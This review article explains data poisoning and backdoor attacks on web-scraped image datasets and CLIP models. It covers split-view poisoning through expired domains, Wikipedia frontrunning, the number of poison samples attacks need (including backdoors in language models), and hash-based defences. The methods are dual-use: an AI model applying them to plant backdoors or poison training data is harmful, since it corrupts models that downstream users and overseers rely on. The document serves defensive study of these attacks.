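# Defending web-scraped image training sets against data poisoning and backdoors

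## How web-scraped image datasets are built and how they can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. When people assemble and label a dataset by hand, the attacker's main difficulty is getting a bad example past them. Many current image models, however, are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures that software has collected from the public web, where anyone can publish a picture.

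Defenders can check that a downloaded image is the one the dataset's compilers saw, choose and document their sources more carefully, search the collected images for poison, train in a way that reduces its effect, or test the finished model. How much these defenses help depends on how the data gets from a web page into the model and how many poisoned images an attacker needs.

### From web page to training set

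The best-documented web-scraped image datasets come from LAION, an open research group. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu et al., 2021) contains about 400 million image-text pairs, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) contains 5.85 billion.

Both projects used web pages that Common Crawl had already collected. Common Crawl is a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. LAION's software searched the code of each archived page for every image with alt-text, a short description that the page's author can add for screen readers to read aloud to blind visitors and for browsers to show when the image doesn't display. Each image's address and alt-text formed a candidate pair. For the larger dataset, about 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images.

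Automatic filters then removed very short texts, very small files and duplicates, followed by every pair whose image and text an existing model scored as a poor match. For LAION-5B, the matching step alone removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates. People chose the thresholds (for LAION-400M, after looking at examples), but nobody checked the pairs one by one. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes much the same steps in DataComp, a later project. The filters exist because raw web pairs are messy. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists captions that don't match their images, boilerplate, spam and duplicates among the usual problems.

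LAION published the final dataset as a list, without the images themselves. Each row holds an image's URL, its text, its dimensions, the matching score and a few automatic content ratings. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give the usual reasons for publishing this way as storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on a URL-list dataset like this has to download the images again. LAION supplied a tool for this, which its makers say downloads 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine.

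The compilers and the user can see different pictures, because the user gets whatever each address serves on the day of the download, which may be months or years after the filters ran. In a split-view poisoning attack, someone deliberately swaps the picture during that time.

The LAION-5B paper calls the dataset unfinished, recommends it for academic research only, and advises against deploying models trained on it without careful investigation. It also notes that the makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had trained on subsets of the dataset.

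### How CLIP learns from captions

LAION used the model CLIP for its matching step, and most research on poisoned web images studies attacks on CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

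CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training batch contains $N$ image-text pairs from the web. Combining every image in the batch with every text gives $N^2$ combinations, of which $N$ are the original pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the image and text in each original pair have similar embeddings, while those in the other combinations have dissimilar ones.

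Write $s_{jk}$ for the similarity between the embedding of image $j$ and the embedding of text $k$. The quantity that training minimises, in the form that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give it, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

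The first half measures how well each image's own text stands out among all the texts in the batch. The second half does the same for each text among all the images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model adjusts during training, sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from good matches. If the model can't tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, every fraction equals $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$, or about 10.4 with the batches of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used. The loss can fall below that only if images and texts that arrived together move closer than those that didn't.

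The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. In older image recognition, a paid person looked at each picture and chose a label from a fixed list. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites an estimate that labelling ImageNet, the standard dataset of that kind, with 1,000 categories, cost several million dollars. CLIP uses captions instead of these labels, and a caption is whatever somebody typed into a web page. This saves money and gives CLIP a wide vocabulary.

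After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was never explicitly taught. The user writes a text for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a banana"), computes the embeddings of the texts and the new picture, and assigns the picture to the category whose text embedding is closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and most of the attack figures below refer to it.

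### What a poisoned pair teaches

Suppose an attacker wants a model to associate any picture containing a small checkerboard patch with "banana". They take photographs of buses, dogs and kitchens, paste the patch onto each, and pair each with a caption about bananas. If these pairs enter the training set, training moves each image's representation towards its caption's, as it does for any other pair. The photographs have little in common except the patch, so the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to move any image with the patch towards the banana captions.

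The result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the patch. Carlini and Terzis found that two random photographs have a similarity of about 0.1 in an ordinary CLIP model. In a model they had backdoored, the similarity was 0.78 when both photographs carried the patch. None of their poisoned or backdoored models was significantly less accurate in zero-shot tests on pictures without the patch, so checking only the accuracy on clean pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

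The banana example comes from *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which describes experiments in which CLIP models were trained on 500,000 captioned images. Of these, 1,500 were poisoned with "banana" as the target, a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) of 0.3%. The paper uses the standard measure of the damage, the attack success rate, which here is the percentage of patched test images that the model classifies as "banana".

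Targeted poisoning doesn't need a trigger. The attacker picks a single photograph, such as one of a particular dog, and plants copies of it with various captions about bananas. The trained model then classifies that photograph as a banana but still classifies other dogs correctly. Searching for suspicious patches won't reveal this attack because it doesn't add any to the images.

A clean-label poison is even harder to spot. The attacker pastes the patch onto photographs that do show bananas and leaves their accurate captions unchanged. The model can still learn to associate the patch with bananas, because they appear together far more often than they would by chance. But each caption matches its image, so comparing the two, as LAION's matching filter does, gives no reason to drop the pair.

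The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that a backdoor attack on CLIP changes the model's embeddings, not just the decision rule of one classifier. Other systems that use those embeddings may therefore inherit the backdoor. But Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification and fail in a new classifier trained on the same embeddings, and they left the reason open.

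### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker considered here is an outsider who can change some images and nothing else. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues assume someone who controls what a few of the listed addresses serve, for instance by buying a lapsed web domain. The attacker can't change the captions, because the list is already public. To plant the banana backdoor, the attacker finds addresses whose captions already mention bananas and puts patched photographs there. The matching filter doesn't catch these photographs because it ran long ago, on the original pictures. But the compilers once had the original files, so if they had published a fingerprint of each one, a user could notice the swap.

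An outsider who also controls captions acts earlier, publishing pages with chosen pictures and alt-text before the crawler visits. Carlini and Terzis assume this degree of control. So do Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *ToxicTextCLIP*, where the attacker uploads between one and 10,000 samples, knows nothing about the model, and has no guarantee that any given sample will enter the dataset. They also show that the trigger can be a word or sentence in the text instead of part of the picture. A file fingerprint is useless against this attacker because the poisoned picture is the one the compilers saw. The filters offer at least a little protection here, since a picture of a bus with a caption about bananas may well score too low to be included. But Carlini and Terzis stress that such filters are meant to remove obvious noise and were never intended as a security mechanism.

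The third attacker is the trainer. Huang and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts only the data and the defender trains the model, from training manipulation, where the attacker controls both the data and the training procedure and then offers the finished model for download. Whoever downloads it can't screen the training data or change how the model was trained. They can only examine or modify the model itself, and theorists have shown that in some settings a trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

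Most of the literature on defending web-scraped image datasets deals with the two outside attackers. Figures for how much poisoned data an attack needs depend on which of the two the experimenters assumed.

### How few poisons suffice

Before 2021, attacks on ordinary supervised classifiers typically required control of about 1% of the training data or more, which would mean millions of images for a dataset of CLIP's size. Carlini and Terzis lowered that figure by orders of magnitude. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned web images, and varied the number of poisoned pairs, training 32 separate models for each backdoor setting. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time. Targeted poisoning, which makes the model misread a chosen photograph as a chosen category, succeeded 40% of the time with just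 three poisoned pairs out of 3 million.

Later papers tend to describe the backdoor result as stronger than the original experiment found. Huang and colleagues cite an almost perfect success rate with 0.01% of the data poisoned, but the original figure was 50% in zero-shot classification. Success evidently depends on the set-up, including the trigger, the captions and the training run, so 0.01% is better read as an order of magnitude than as a threshold.

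These experiments gave the attacker full control of the captions, and the dataset was small by web standards. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues later used a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, and simulated an attacker who can only swap images. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own local copy (0.00025% of the total) and trained a CLIP model on the result. It misclassified the targeted images as intended in 60% of cases. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is the closest thing to a full-scale test of the weakest attacker, but the 60% is a rough figure because it rests on one training run with ten target categories. Both attacks were targeted, so the results don't show how many swapped images a backdoor would need at that scale.

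A larger dataset offers some protection if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, because the attacker then has to supply more images, but it offers none if the attacker needs only a fixed number of images.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from text. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The amount of clean text increased in proportion to model size, so the largest models received over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250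 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. In these documents, gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

Anthropic, in its own account of the study, is careful about how far this goes: the backdoor was simple and its effect low-stakes, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. (A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more elaborate backdoor in language models with 0.1% of the training text and found that success rose with model size.)

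Carlini and Terzis ran an older, smaller experiment of this kind on images. They kept the number of poisoned images at 300 while increasing the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million images, and the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With only 75 poisoned images, it held up to a million images, then weakened at two and three million. They interpreted this to mean that the poison has to appear often enough, and that beyond this point more clean data does little to dilute it. They also found larger models easier to backdoor than smaller ones, though the larger models had only 30 million parameters.

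Their own figures for targeted poisoning fit the idea of a constant number of poisons less well. On a second dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. On Conceptual Captions, three poisons made up the same proportion of the dataset and succeeded twice as often. The datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the language-model result fully applies to images. A constant number is well supported for one simple backdoor in text and plausible for image backdoors in datasets of up to a few million images. Applying it to larger datasets, up to the billions of images in LAION-5B, is an extrapolation.

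Other kinds of image model vary in how easily they can be poisoned. *Nightshade* (2023) describes an attack that makes an image generator respond to a request for one thing with a picture of another. It succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and over 84% with 200. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures seem harder to poison. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such systems, reports that several image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the training data was poisoned and became reliable only at about 5%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three triggers had success rates of 99%, 93% and 37% when 10% of the examples were poisoned, but all three failed every time at 0.1%.

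These last two results come from fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a comparatively small set of examples. A thousandth of that set may be only a handful of images. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their proportion, attacks on fine-tuning should fail at poisoning rates that would be ample in a set of 400 million. That would reconcile the findings, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

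### What checking by hand would take

The obvious defence is to inspect every image, but at one second per image, with no breaks, one person working full-time would need about 111,000 hours, or some 55 years, to check 400 million images. LAION-5B would take more than 800 years. A very large company could perhaps pay for that once, but it would lose the low cost that made web data attractive.

Sampling is less hopeless. If a share $p$ of the images is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ images misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the inspector needs

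$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

This rule is accurate enough for the first three rows of the table. In the last row, the sample is a large part of the whole set, and the figure accounts for that.

| Poisoned images | Size of dataset | Poisoning rate | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one hit | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 8 hours |
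| 1,000 | 400 million | 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 333 hours |
| 250 | 400 million | 0.00006% | 4.8 million | 1,331 hours |
| 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 1.9 million | 526 hours |

(The third row borrows its 250 from the language-model study, purely to show the scale. Nobody has shown that 250 images would do.)

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a spot check is feasible because it takes eight hours, or one working day. At the lower rates that suffice for targeted poisoning, it takes months. After finding one poisoned image, the inspector knows that an attack has taken place, but any other poisons are still in the dataset. The inspector can use the image as an example to search for them, which helps a lot if they all carry the same visible patch and much less otherwise.

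These numbers hold only if the inspector recognises every poisoned image on sight. If they recognise only one in ten, the samples in the first three rows have to be ten times as large. No sample is large enough for the last row, because with three poisons even an inspector who looked at all 3 million images would have only about a 27% chance of noticing one. One in ten may be pessimistic for the cruder poisons, but ordinary web data contains so many mismatched captions that an inspector might take a bus labelled as a banana for another of them. With a clean-label poison, the caption fits the picture and the inspector can notice only the patch. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack began to work with a patch of just 4 by 4 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, which is 16 pixels out of 50,176.

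## Measurements of how much of a published dataset an outsider could change

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined the live web to find out whether an outsider could put it there, in the study that introduced split-view poisoning, published in 2023 and revised in 2024. Without changing any picture that others would download, they worked out what share of ten published datasets a stranger could have bought control of, what it would have cost, and how many people would have downloaded the altered data.

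The weak point is the domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site (example.com). The holder pays a company called a registrar to register the name for a limited period, and once the registration lapses, anyone can take it over. The new holder decides what every address on the site returns, including the addresses of pictures that a dataset listed years ago.

### Lapsed domains and what they cost

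The researchers looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found that the name didn't exist, so brief outages didn't count. They called an expired domain purchasable if a registrar offered it for sale, and left out names held by speculators, who tend to charge a lot. The table gives their results for four of the datasets. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces, and COYO-700M is a list of image-text pairs much like LAION's. The last column is each dataset's size multiplied by its purchasable share.

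| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Purchasable images, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |

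The purchasable shares are minimums, partly because the researchers asked for prices on no more than 10,000 domains per dataset. At those prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures.

Older datasets are more exposed because domain registrations keep lapsing while the dataset's list of URLs stays fixed. The three oldest in the study, all face datasets from 2010 to 2015, had between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images on expired domains. Three released in 2023, after the first version of the study, had between 0.09% and 0.24%.

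COYO-700M doesn't fit this pattern. Its makers released it on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the researchers checked it the same day. Already 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, so some of the earliest sites had lapsed before anyone outside the project could download a single picture. Downloading promptly is therefore no complete protection. (The delay explains why the figure wasn't zero. It doesn't obviously explain why COYO-700M had five times the expired share of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which came out the same year.)

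Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, accepted the study but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in established security. The researchers agreed that the attack depends on this gap, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the protection, including the three from 2023. Both sides seem right. File fingerprints would expose the swap, but the measurement matters because almost nobody was publishing or checking them.

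### Who was still downloading

A swapped image affects only people who download the dataset after the swap. If everyone who wanted LAION-400M had downloaded it in 2021, an attacker who bought a domain that lapsed in 2022 could not have used it to change anyone's copy.

To see whether downloads continued, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered every picture request with "not found", so downloaders got no more than a dead site would have given them. It received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other programs unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of what it requested from those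 domains also had to be on the dataset's list.

By this standard, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. Conceptual Captions 3M had at least 29 a month, four years after its release, and LAION-400M had at least 10. The three parts of LAION-5B had between two and seven each, but these figures are a little low because people often download only part of LAION-5B, and the 90% rule excludes them. The rule also excludes any team that splits a download across many machines with different addresses.

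The number of downloads was probably higher than 800, but the number of models at risk could be far lower, because the logs don't show whether anyone trained a model on the images, let alone released one. In the logs, 77% of the traffic carried the identifier of a single program, img2dataset, so a check built into that program could protect most downloaders.

### What the purchasable pictures could do

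The 200,000 images in LAION-400M that an attacker could buy control of are of little use for making a model detect apples where there are none, unless enough of their captions mention apples.

The researchers designed around this limit the test in which they swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset. For each of ten ImageNet labels, they found 1,000 captions that contained the label and whose pictures were on purchasable domains. They replaced each label's 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated photograph. Buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000. The 60% success rate means that the trained model gave six of the ten photographs the intended label.

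A second set of ten harmless photographs replaced pictures whose captions LAION's own ratings had marked as unsafe, again 1,000 for each photograph. The target was the safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, which flags an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to that of any concept on a forbidden list. The success rate is above 90% in the study's main text but 90%, or nine out of ten, in the appendix that describes the set-up.

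The poisoning rate of 0.00025% applies to each photograph separately. Because training CLIP is expensive, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in one model, whose training data contained about 20,000 replaced pictures, or 0.005% of the total. There is no evidence that the attacks helped one another, but nobody has repeated the test with a single attack. With ten cases, the 60% rate is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

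The choice of labels matters more because the researchers picked words that occurred at least 1,000 times in captions on cheap domains. A rare species or a little-known person might not appear in that many captions, even on expensive domains. The test shows that an attacker can target common words without controlling the captions, but not that an outsider could pick any target.

### Looking for real attacks

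Buying an expired domain is cheap and takes little skill, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used one to poison a dataset. They looked for sites that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M and could compare them with what the sites later served. Among sites that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images, only one had both changed owners and begun to serve visibly different pictures. It belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. An exact comparison of files turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the domain registration had lapsed temporarily and the original owner had re-encoded the images.

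LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, only their CLIP embeddings. The researchers compared these with the embeddings of images downloaded in April and August 2022. About 175 million images had changed by the first date and 183 million by the second, or roughly 45% of the dataset. The test counted an image as changed if the similarity between its old and new embeddings fell below the strict threshold of 0.99, so many of these were presumably the same photograph at another size or compression. About 4.2 million of the 5.6 million sites hosted at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these sites, including the 700 with the most changes, and found no malicious case. Many sites still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale.

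A few thousand sites out of 4.2 million is about one in a thousand. If an attacker had used 50 small sites, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 3.5% chance of including any of them. A single large site used by an attacker would have been more likely to appear among the 700.

The comparison could also miss a patch of a few pixels, which might leave the similarity above 0.99, especially if the attacker had designed it to. The search required a change of ownership, so it would have missed someone who broke into a site or an owner who swapped their own pictures. It would also have missed a site that served poisoned images only between the two downloads. The result is decent evidence against a large, crude attack on LAION-400M before August 2022, but weak evidence against a small or careful one.

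Deliberately harmful material has since turned up in training data, but the documented cases are in text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the tools that opponents of generative AI use against companies that collect training data. Some feed crawlers false text or faulty code, and others trap them in an endless maze of generated pages. The study found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page from a maze had reached FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in training data.

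The equivalent for images is cloaking, in which artists alter their pictures slightly so that models learn the wrong thing from them. Zhang and colleagues found that people in the online communities they studied discussed cloaking far more often than data poisoning in the narrower sense. They also cite 250,000 downloads of the image-poisoning tool Nightshade in its first five days. Some of the resulting pictures have very likely reached an image dataset, but Zhang and colleagues traced only text and code. Cloaked pictures would enter a dataset through the original crawl, so nobody would need to take over a listed address.

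### Frontrunning

Split-view poisoning requires control of an address for as long as people keep downloading from it. Carlini and colleagues also measured exposure to frontrunning, an attack that needs control for only a few minutes. It targets datasets that draw on scheduled copies, or snapshots, of a site that anyone can edit. The attacker makes a harmful edit just before the snapshot is taken, so the bad version stays in the snapshot even if editors soon repair the live page.

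Their example was Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Each snapshot takes nearly a day to make and copies articles in a fixed order. The researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Volunteers undo most vandalism in less than half an hour, but roughly 32% of their corrections come more than an hour after the edit.

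They estimated from these two distributions that harmful edits could have entered the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits and used only Wikipedia's public records of past edits. The estimate is cautious because it allows only one attempt per article, but it leaves out limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users, which the researchers say would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

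This mainly concerns text, because the snapshots supply articles to language models, whereas users of an image dataset that lists Wikipedia pictures download them from the pictures' own addresses. Even for text, how much the 6.5% matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) puts that share at 4.3% for the language model OLMo, which would expose about 0.28% of its training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the share is 0.067% of documents in a more recent collection, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. Waiting before finalizing each snapshot would reduce both figures by giving editors time to remove the bad edits.

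### Changes since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a full recount of the expired domains. The closest to a repeat is *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal check from October 2023 on the OffSecML security wiki. It covered the first 10,000 domains in Conceptual Captions and still found cheap expired ones, but it gives no total to compare with the earlier figures.

A privacy audit offers better numbers on a related question, how quickly the images listed in a dataset stop loading. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to download a random 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion images listed in DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B. All of them had loaded when the list was compiled in March 2023, but 21.4% failed to load in April 2025, a loss of roughly a tenth per year.

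Most of those failures don't mean that a domain is for sale. About 1.2 million of the 2.7 million missing images were on sites that still served other pictures from the list. The remaining 1.5 million, or 12% of the sample, were on sites from which nothing loaded. Some of these sites had started blocking automated downloads, and one large site now shows a login page. Nothing can load from a lapsed domain that has no new owner, so at most 12% of the sample was on such domains, and the true share may be much lower. An image that fails to load is harmless unless someone registers the domain and the address starts to return pictures again.

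New owners registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations, according to a count by the security company Infoblox reported in TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Infoblox estimates that one group spent over $7 million on old names to gain their visitors and search engine standing. A poisoner can no longer buy a name cheaply once a spammer holds it, but the spammer now controls the images listed there and has no reason to keep them intact. Infoblox didn't look at how many of these domains appear in image datasets.

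The old lists are still in use. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a planned download of 941 million images from DataComp's addresses, with 372 million attempted at the time of writing. Exposure has probably grown since 2022 for anyone who downloads this way without checking the files, because more of the listed domains' registrations have lapsed. This is an inference from how domains work and from the rising number of dead links, and no one has measured it directly.

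Some newer datasets avoid the problem by supplying the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does so because other people can change what an open web link returns. *MONET* (2026) includes the image files for all 103.8 million of its image-text pairs, so later changes at the original URLs cannot affect its users. But about 71 million of its images come from LAION-2B-en, COYO-700M and Conceptual 12M, which are URL-list datasets. If someone had replaced one of those images before MONET's makers obtained their copy, and the replacement had passed their filters, every MONET user would now receive it.

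## Trials of checks that a downloaded image is the original

Cryptographic hashes are file fingerprints that would expose a split-view swap. A hash is computed from the file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

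### How the check works

While compiling the dataset, the curator downloads each image $x$, computes its hash $h=H(x)$, and publishes $h$ in the same row as the address and caption. Later, a user's program downloads whatever the address now returns, $x'$, and computes $H(x')$. The program keeps the image if $H(x')=h$ and discards it otherwise.

The hashes for all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 187 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 240 terabytes that the *img2dataset* documentation on GitHub gives for the downloaded images.

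A match means that the user has the same bytes the curator hashed, but a picture that someone poisoned before the crawler visited will match too. The check also depends on an honest curator, since whoever controls the list can change the hashes in it. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages a classifier by altering its training data, advises defenders to first secure a master copy that they know to be clean and then compare hashes.

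A hash can reveal only changes made after somebody computes it. Nobody kept the original files of LAION-400M, so the hashes that its makers later published must describe a later download. If an attacker had swapped a picture in the meantime, the hash would match the swapped version. In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a revised dataset, LAION (2024) dates its hashes for LAION-5B to early 2023. That is also after the original release, so the same gap exists unless LAION computed the hashes from copies it had saved earlier.

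LAION used MD5, an older hash function. Researchers can readily produce two files with the same MD5 hash if they design both, but no one has publicly shown a practical way to match a file that somebody else made. *Trainwreck* therefore overstates the danger from a stranger who buys a lapsed domain when it warns that an attacker may easily pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. An attacker who owned the picture from the start could exploit MD5, though not SHA-256, by preparing a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, letting the crawler collect the harmless one, and swapping them later.

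### The cost on Conceptual Captions

Websites often change their images for harmless reasons. They recompress, crop or resize them, or upload a sharper version, and each of these changes the file's hash. Carlini and colleagues had the files from the first download of Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018, so they could measure how often this happens by downloading from the same addresses again in 2023.

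| Conceptual Captions 3M | Images | Share of the original list | Share of those still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% | |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% | 100% |
| Online, hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% | 38% |
| Online, hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% | 62% |

A strict check therefore keeps only 38% of the images a user can still download. The worst thing the researchers found in their earlier search of this dataset for real attacks was a domain speculator's advertisement, so nearly all of the 1.8 million rejected images were presumably harmless. The check catches every swapped image, but its false positive rate (the share of clean images it wrongly flags) is about 62%.

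The check would reject a smaller share of images from a newer list. If the images changed at a steady pace, about 18% of those still online changed each year, so a user who ran the check one year after the curator computed the hashes would keep about 82% of them. The steady pace is a guess, because there are measurements from only two dates.

Carlini and colleagues argue that losing two-thirds of the dataset makes it far less useful. Experiments in *DataComp* (2023) suggest that this may be too pessimistic for larger datasets. *DataComp* trained CLIP models on random subsets of a pool of web images while holding computation fixed. Larger subsets always gave better models, but accuracy dropped substantially only when the subset was a small fraction of the pool. Selecting images by quality even beat using the whole pool. At the largest scale, a model trained on the 30% of pairs whose image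 and text matched best classified 76.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 72.3% for one trained on all 12.8 billion pairs.

A hash check, though, removes images regardless of quality, and the losses aren't random. It drops pictures from sites that routinely reprocess their files, probably including many large commercial ones, and tends to keep those from pages that haven't changed for years. Conceptual Captions also has fewer images to spare, since even *DataComp*'s smallest pool had four times as many. Carlini and colleagues didn't train a model on the 1.1 million matching images, so the loss in accuracy remains unmeasured.

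### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when an image changes in harmless ways. A simple version shrinks the image to a tiny grey copy and records whether each region is lighter or darker than average, which gives a short string of bits. Two images count as the same if their strings differ in only a few bits. Recompressing a photograph hardly alters its pattern of light and dark, so users who accepted near matches could recover many of the 1.8 million rejected images. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes.

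But the tolerance that recovers those images also helps an attacker. Because a perceptual hash changes gradually, the attacker can start from a poisoned picture and adjust it little by little until its hash is close enough to the original's. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, which changes completely with every alteration, so the attacker can't tell whether one attempt came closer than another.

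Carlini and colleagues cite three studies from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers deceived perceptual hashes with altered pictures. Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye studied alterations that stop scanning software from recognising a known picture. A poisoner instead needs a different picture that the software matches to the original. Struppek and colleagues forced such matches in NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find known illegal photographs. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. That seems right if the aim is guaranteed protection, but none of the three studies tested whether a picture altered to force a match would still poison a model. Carlini and colleagues leave the question of how well such looser checks work to future research.

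A clean-label backdoor may get past a perceptual hash without being adapted to evade it, because the attacker can add a small patch to the images already at the listed addresses. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes, so they could easily miss the patch, whereas a cryptographic hash would catch it.

Domain ownership records might offer a safer way to recover some changed pictures. An attacker who uses a lapsed domain has to register it, so a user could keep a changed picture if the domain still has the same owner as when the dataset was released. Carlini and colleagues used ownership changes to search for past attacks but didn't test them as a filter. Such a filter would still miss changes made by a hostile owner or by someone who broke into the site.

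### Who publishes hashes and who checks them

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of every affected dataset about the attack and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. Six lists later included the hashes. The table shows the status of these and some other datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Published fingerprint of each image |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Cryptographic hash, added in version 1.2 |
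| FaceScrub | 2014 | Cryptographic hash |
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M | 2018, 2021 | SHA-256, added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | SHA-256, added after the study |
| LAION-5B (three lists) | 2022 | Added after the study: SHA-256 according to Carlini and colleagues, MD5 according to LAION |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | None |
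| DataComp CommonPool | 2023 | SHA-256 |
| Re-LAION-5B | 2024 | MD5 |

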